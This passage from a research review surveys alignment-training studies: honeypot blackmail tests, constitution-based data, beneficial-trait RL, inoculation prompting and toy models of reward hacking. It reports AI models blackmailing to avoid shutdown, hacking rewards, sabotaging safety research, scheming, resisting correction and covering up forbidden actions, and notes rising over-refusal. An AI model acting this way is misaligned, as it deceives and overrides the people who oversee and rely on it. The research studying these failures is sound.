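The assistant refused the bait in every honeypot example, so something other than its choice must explain the gap between 15% and 3%. To get the better examples, the researchers told the model that wrote them to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then deleted these instructions before training. A model could learn many lessons from a refusal alone, including "avoid this particular kind of trap", and an explanation rules some of them out.

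In the advice data, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight asks the assistant what to do. This is very different from the test, since the assistant uses no tools and faces no threat itself. After training on this data, a model in the blackmail scenario listed its options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and decided to accept a shutdown that the company's leaders had approved.

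Most of the benefit depended on one step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, so practice in giving advice achieved little by itself. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the reasons they contain. These are also only the reasons the model gives to users, since the researchers had switched off its private reasoning in this data.

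Training on near-copies of a test lowered the honeypot scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Developers who train this way may hide the symptom they were using to detect the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

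Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the constitution directly through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles. Other researchers used the same method to change o3's beliefs about its grader. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories targeted blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the character set boundaries or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether these psychological details matter or whether any stories about kind AI systems would work as well.

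Models learned the facts in the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content, possibly because they acquire most of their knowledge from documents during early training. A chat that states an unfamiliar fact may also teach them that assistants make things up. But a model can know what Claude is supposed to value without valuing it. After this training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and the difference remained in Opus 4.5.

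### Rewarding good conduct in realistic settings

Reinforcement learning (RL) can strengthen good habits as well as reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far good habits spread. They had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and had its own marking criteria. They then trained one model on standard RL data with 5% replaced by these conversations, and another with the same amount of RL on standard data only.

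The two models responded differently, for example, to a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine (a sedative) and wanted only film recommendations. The standard model recommended films. The other model warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urged the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose gradually, and then suggested some films.

The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and usefulness, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. To test whether the effect extended to other subjects, the researchers trained another model with beneficial examples about health alone. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose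 from 0.14 to 0.40.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas with the original reward it improved significantly on seven. These gains therefore required rewarding the model for handling difficult situations well, not just exposing it to them.

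Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that training strengthens traits that affect many kinds of behaviour. They looked for such traits by comparing the scores of OpenAI models on a large set of alignment tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, with an average correlation of 0.11. This is consistent with a weak shared tendency towards good behaviour.

Variety also helped in Anthropic's work. Kutasov and colleagues took RL exercises in which users make harmful requests and added more elaborate instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed. The users' requests stayed the same, but honeypot scores improved slightly faster during training.

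Some of OpenAI's gain may come from caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and its refusals in everyday conversation rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Caution can't explain the whole gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. It may also have become better at recognising tests. It did better on 14 of the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, but its average lead was only 3.6 points.

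The good behaviour was also harder to undo. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser cut the standard model's average score on health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but cut the score of the model with beneficial training only from 0.46 to 0.34. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which usually causes broader misbehaviour. On three tests outside medicine, the model with beneficial training lost on average 0.26 points less than the comparison model. However, the comparison model had received no RL, so a long RL run of any kind might have had the same effect.

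None of this establishes why the model behaves well. A reward-seeker that had learned that graders reward honesty would also score highly on most of these tests. Researchers could check for reward-seeking by giving copies of the model contrasting beliefs about the grader, as they did with o3.

In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, using their own data, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

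### Changing what rewarded behaviour means

Sometimes developers can't remove every opportunity to cheat from training. They can try to limit the damage with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but because it is then following an instruction, rewarding it is less likely to turn it into a system that breaks rules.

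The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own RL environments. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught models facts about reward hacks, then trained them with RL on tasks they could hack. The models reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, they began to misbehave in other ways, and some tried to sabotage safety research. An inoculation-type intervention reduced this wider misbehaviour. Wichers and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models told to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave once the instruction was removed.

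One explanation, from the essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), is that a model tries out motives as well as actions during RL, and the reward constrains the motives far less. A model that hits on a reward hack while trying to help in a confusing environment gets the same reward as one that believes it has found an exploit, but the two may behave very differently in other situations. The essay notes that the inoculation prompts in Anthropic's study changed how the models generalised even though their behaviour in training was the same. It adds that training on correct outcomes can increase reward hacking if the model considers exploits in its written reasoning.

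Blocking a reward hack creates training pressure to get around the block. Inoculation leaves the reward available, so it faces less of this pressure. The essay warns that long RL training could still defeat inoculation if a model learned to describe its motives as good while something else drove its behaviour, much as people rationalise. It also concedes that no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of motives from that of actions.

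When Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to be ruthless before examples in which the assistant behaved very well, the later rate of misaligned behaviour fell further than it did without the instruction. This looks like the reverse of inoculation, where the model learns less from bad behaviour because the prompt accounts for it. The instruction to be ruthless makes good behaviour more surprising, and the model seems to learn more from it.

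However, the permission to cheat has to be limited to training, because an inoculated model has practised cheating and may do it again wherever cheating seems acceptable. Developers also have to know roughly which behaviour to permit, which is difficult if the model finds a hack that nobody expected.

### Shaping motives before reinforcement learning

If RL strengthens whatever motives are present when it starts, developers could try to supply good ones beforehand. The research group Geodesic studied this with a toy model in which a system chooses among a few actions. Each action has a score, and a higher score makes the action more likely. Training changes the score of action *i* in proportion to

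πᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄),

where πᵢ is the chance of choosing the action, Rᵢ is its reward, and R̄ is the system's average reward at that moment. As with reasoning about reward in *Physics of RL*, a rare action gets only a weak push, however good its reward.

Suppose that honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and earns an average reward of 0.8, a hack always works and earns 1, and failing earns nothing. The formula gives these pushes for three sets of starting chances:

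| Honest work | Hack | Failure | Push on honest work | Push on the hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80% | +0.062 | +0.082 |
| 10% | 1% | 89% | +0.071 | +0.009 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | −0.0002 | +0.0002 |

If the system starts out equally likely to work honestly and to hack, training favours the hack. If the hack starts at a probability of 1%, training at first pushes about eight times as hard towards honest work as towards the hack, so honest work becomes dominant first. But in the idealised model this only delays the hack, which always takes over eventually. Once the system no longer fails, training pushes slightly against honest work and still pushes towards the hack. Real training also learns from small random samples, so even a system that starts with a low chance of hacking may happen to try the hack early and then settle on it.

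Starting points matter even more when different motives lead to the same actions in training. Geodesic gave the system an aligned and a misaligned motive that worked equally well on the training task and differed only in new situations. The motive that was more common at the start became steadily more dominant. Runs with different starting mixtures had identical training records but behaved differently outside training, so nobody could have told from the records which motive had become dominant.

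Good motives might also have a natural advantage. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive may predict rewarded behaviour slightly less well than a sincere one, because schemers sometimes stop pretending too early. Training might then gradually favour sincerity. Geodesic stresses that none of this proves anything about language models, which have far more than three possible actions and train on many tasks.

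Two experiments on language models support different conclusions. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then gave all four RL on exercises about harmful requests. The three models trained on the documents kept their advantage after RL, and documents and RL together worked better than RL alone.

The other experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), started from the synthetic stories that Tice and colleagues had used on much smaller models. Korbak and colleagues took a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini after its initial training. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well and another on 230,000 about AI systems choosing badly. A third copy got no extra documents. All three then went through RL on mathematics, programming and question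 answering, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In conversation, the two copies that had read documents scored about the same on most tests. The copy that had read about good behaviour did better on a blackmail test, but the one that had read about bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

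Both copies trained on the documents matched or beat the third in every conversation test. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on either kind of document about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily from RL. If so, the documents' topic matters more than the lesson they teach.

Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Anthropic's documents set out detailed principles and the reasoning behind them, while OpenAI's mostly described a single choice and why the AI made it. Anthropic then trained its models with RL that rewarded harmlessness, which is a gentler test of whether good motives last. OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct answers, which is closer to the problem case in Geodesic's toy model.

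### When to stop updating desires

If long training eventually teaches a system to exploit its reward, developers could stop changing its desires once those desires seem good. Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The kind of AI he has in mind updates its picture of the world from what it observes and updates its desires from reward. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact and keeps the same desires, while someone who tries a new hobby and loves it gains a desire. A system must keep learning facts to be useful, but developers could switch off or restrict the updates to its desires.

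Continuing to update the system's desires makes them fit the reward more and more closely, including its mistakes, which the system may learn to exploit, as Byrnes's health assistant would. Stopping the updates also carries a risk, because the desires then depend on what the system happened to learn first and may extend badly to situations nobody had in mind.

Stopping everything at a fixed time works only if the system learns the intended desire before the unintended one. Byrnes doubts that it will. A desire not to mislead people and a desire not to get caught both require a model of what other people believe, so neither is clearly simpler. He expects the desire not to get caught to develop first, because people visibly get annoyed when they catch a lie. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire.

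Byrnes finds it more promising to block some updates and allow others. Developers might locate a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a system, make it a very strong desire, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. A system could also protect its own desires, as Byrnes does when he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. This is welcome if the desires are good, but if they are bad, it means the system is resisting correction.

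Human compassion may work by selective updating too. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it destroy a distant planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out. By contrast, an AI system that earned reward each time it broke a rule undetected would learn to break more rules. Byrnes thinks people learn how to feel about others mainly when those others are physically present, and mostly don't unlearn it when they are absent. The thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant to him even though he could never see it.

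Even after a desire stops changing, the concept it depends on can shift as the system learns. Suppose a system wants human flourishing and then discovers an action that fits some parts of the idea and violates others. A person would keep imagining the outcome and checking how it felt. Byrnes argues that "flourishing" seems clear to us because it is partly a synonym for "good", so we consult our own moral reactions whenever we apply it. A system without those reactions might decide almost at random whether the action counts as flourishing, or form a new concept that it doesn't care about.

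A reader of the essay thought this too pessimistic, arguing that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions picked up from text and later training. The reader also argued that people get much of their morality from culture rather than instinct, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among those who saw its victims every day. Byrnes had anticipated the point about language models. He thinks they judge strange science-fiction cases well because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them, and that a truly new world would be a harder test.

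The disagreement is partly about how severe the failure would be. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures, but admits he has no crisp argument for this, and he offers no way out of the dilemma. The dilemma also arises in Geodesic's toy model, where stopping RL before the hack takes over preserves honest work, but only in a system that started out more inclined to it.

### How far the good behaviour spreads

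Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This qualifies the results of Kutasov and colleagues most directly, since they come from the same company and concern the same kind of training. The researchers tried many versions of their data and reported the best, judging it mainly on three honeypots and older models. Lindsey's remark suggests that a success like the one with ethical advice is not typical. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey still lists attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the things Claude and other AI systems have done.

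The remark also gives more weight to OpenAI's midtraining result, in which the documents had less effect as the tests became less similar to them. It bears less directly on Jagadeesh and colleagues, who trained different models and measured transfer across 53 tests. But the advantage they found was smaller on real users' conversations and much weaker in the replication on other models, so their result may also depend on the particular model and data.
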